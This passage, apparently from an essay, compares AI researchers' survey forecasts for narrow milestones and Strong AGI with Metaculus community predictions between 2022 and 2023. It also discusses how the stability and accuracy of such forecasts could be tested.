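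The researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks support the same conclusion. Their dates for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved only one year earlier on average, while the Metaculus median for Strong AGI moved almost 26 years earlier. If the researchers would already have said 2035 or 2040 for Strong AGI in the summer of 2022, they were more optimistic about the Metaculus tests than the Metaculus crowd was then, and less optimistic a year later, though their own views had changed little.

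To find out how stable these beliefs are, someone would have to ask the same researchers the same question twice within a few weeks, before AI has had time to change. The 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues contacted again don't provide this test, because three years had passed and they had good reasons to change their minds. One could also compare the answers with what happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* does this with the median forecasts for the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey, but its author found it hard and subjective to decide when AI had first achieved something. HLMI and FAOL can't be checked this way until they happen.
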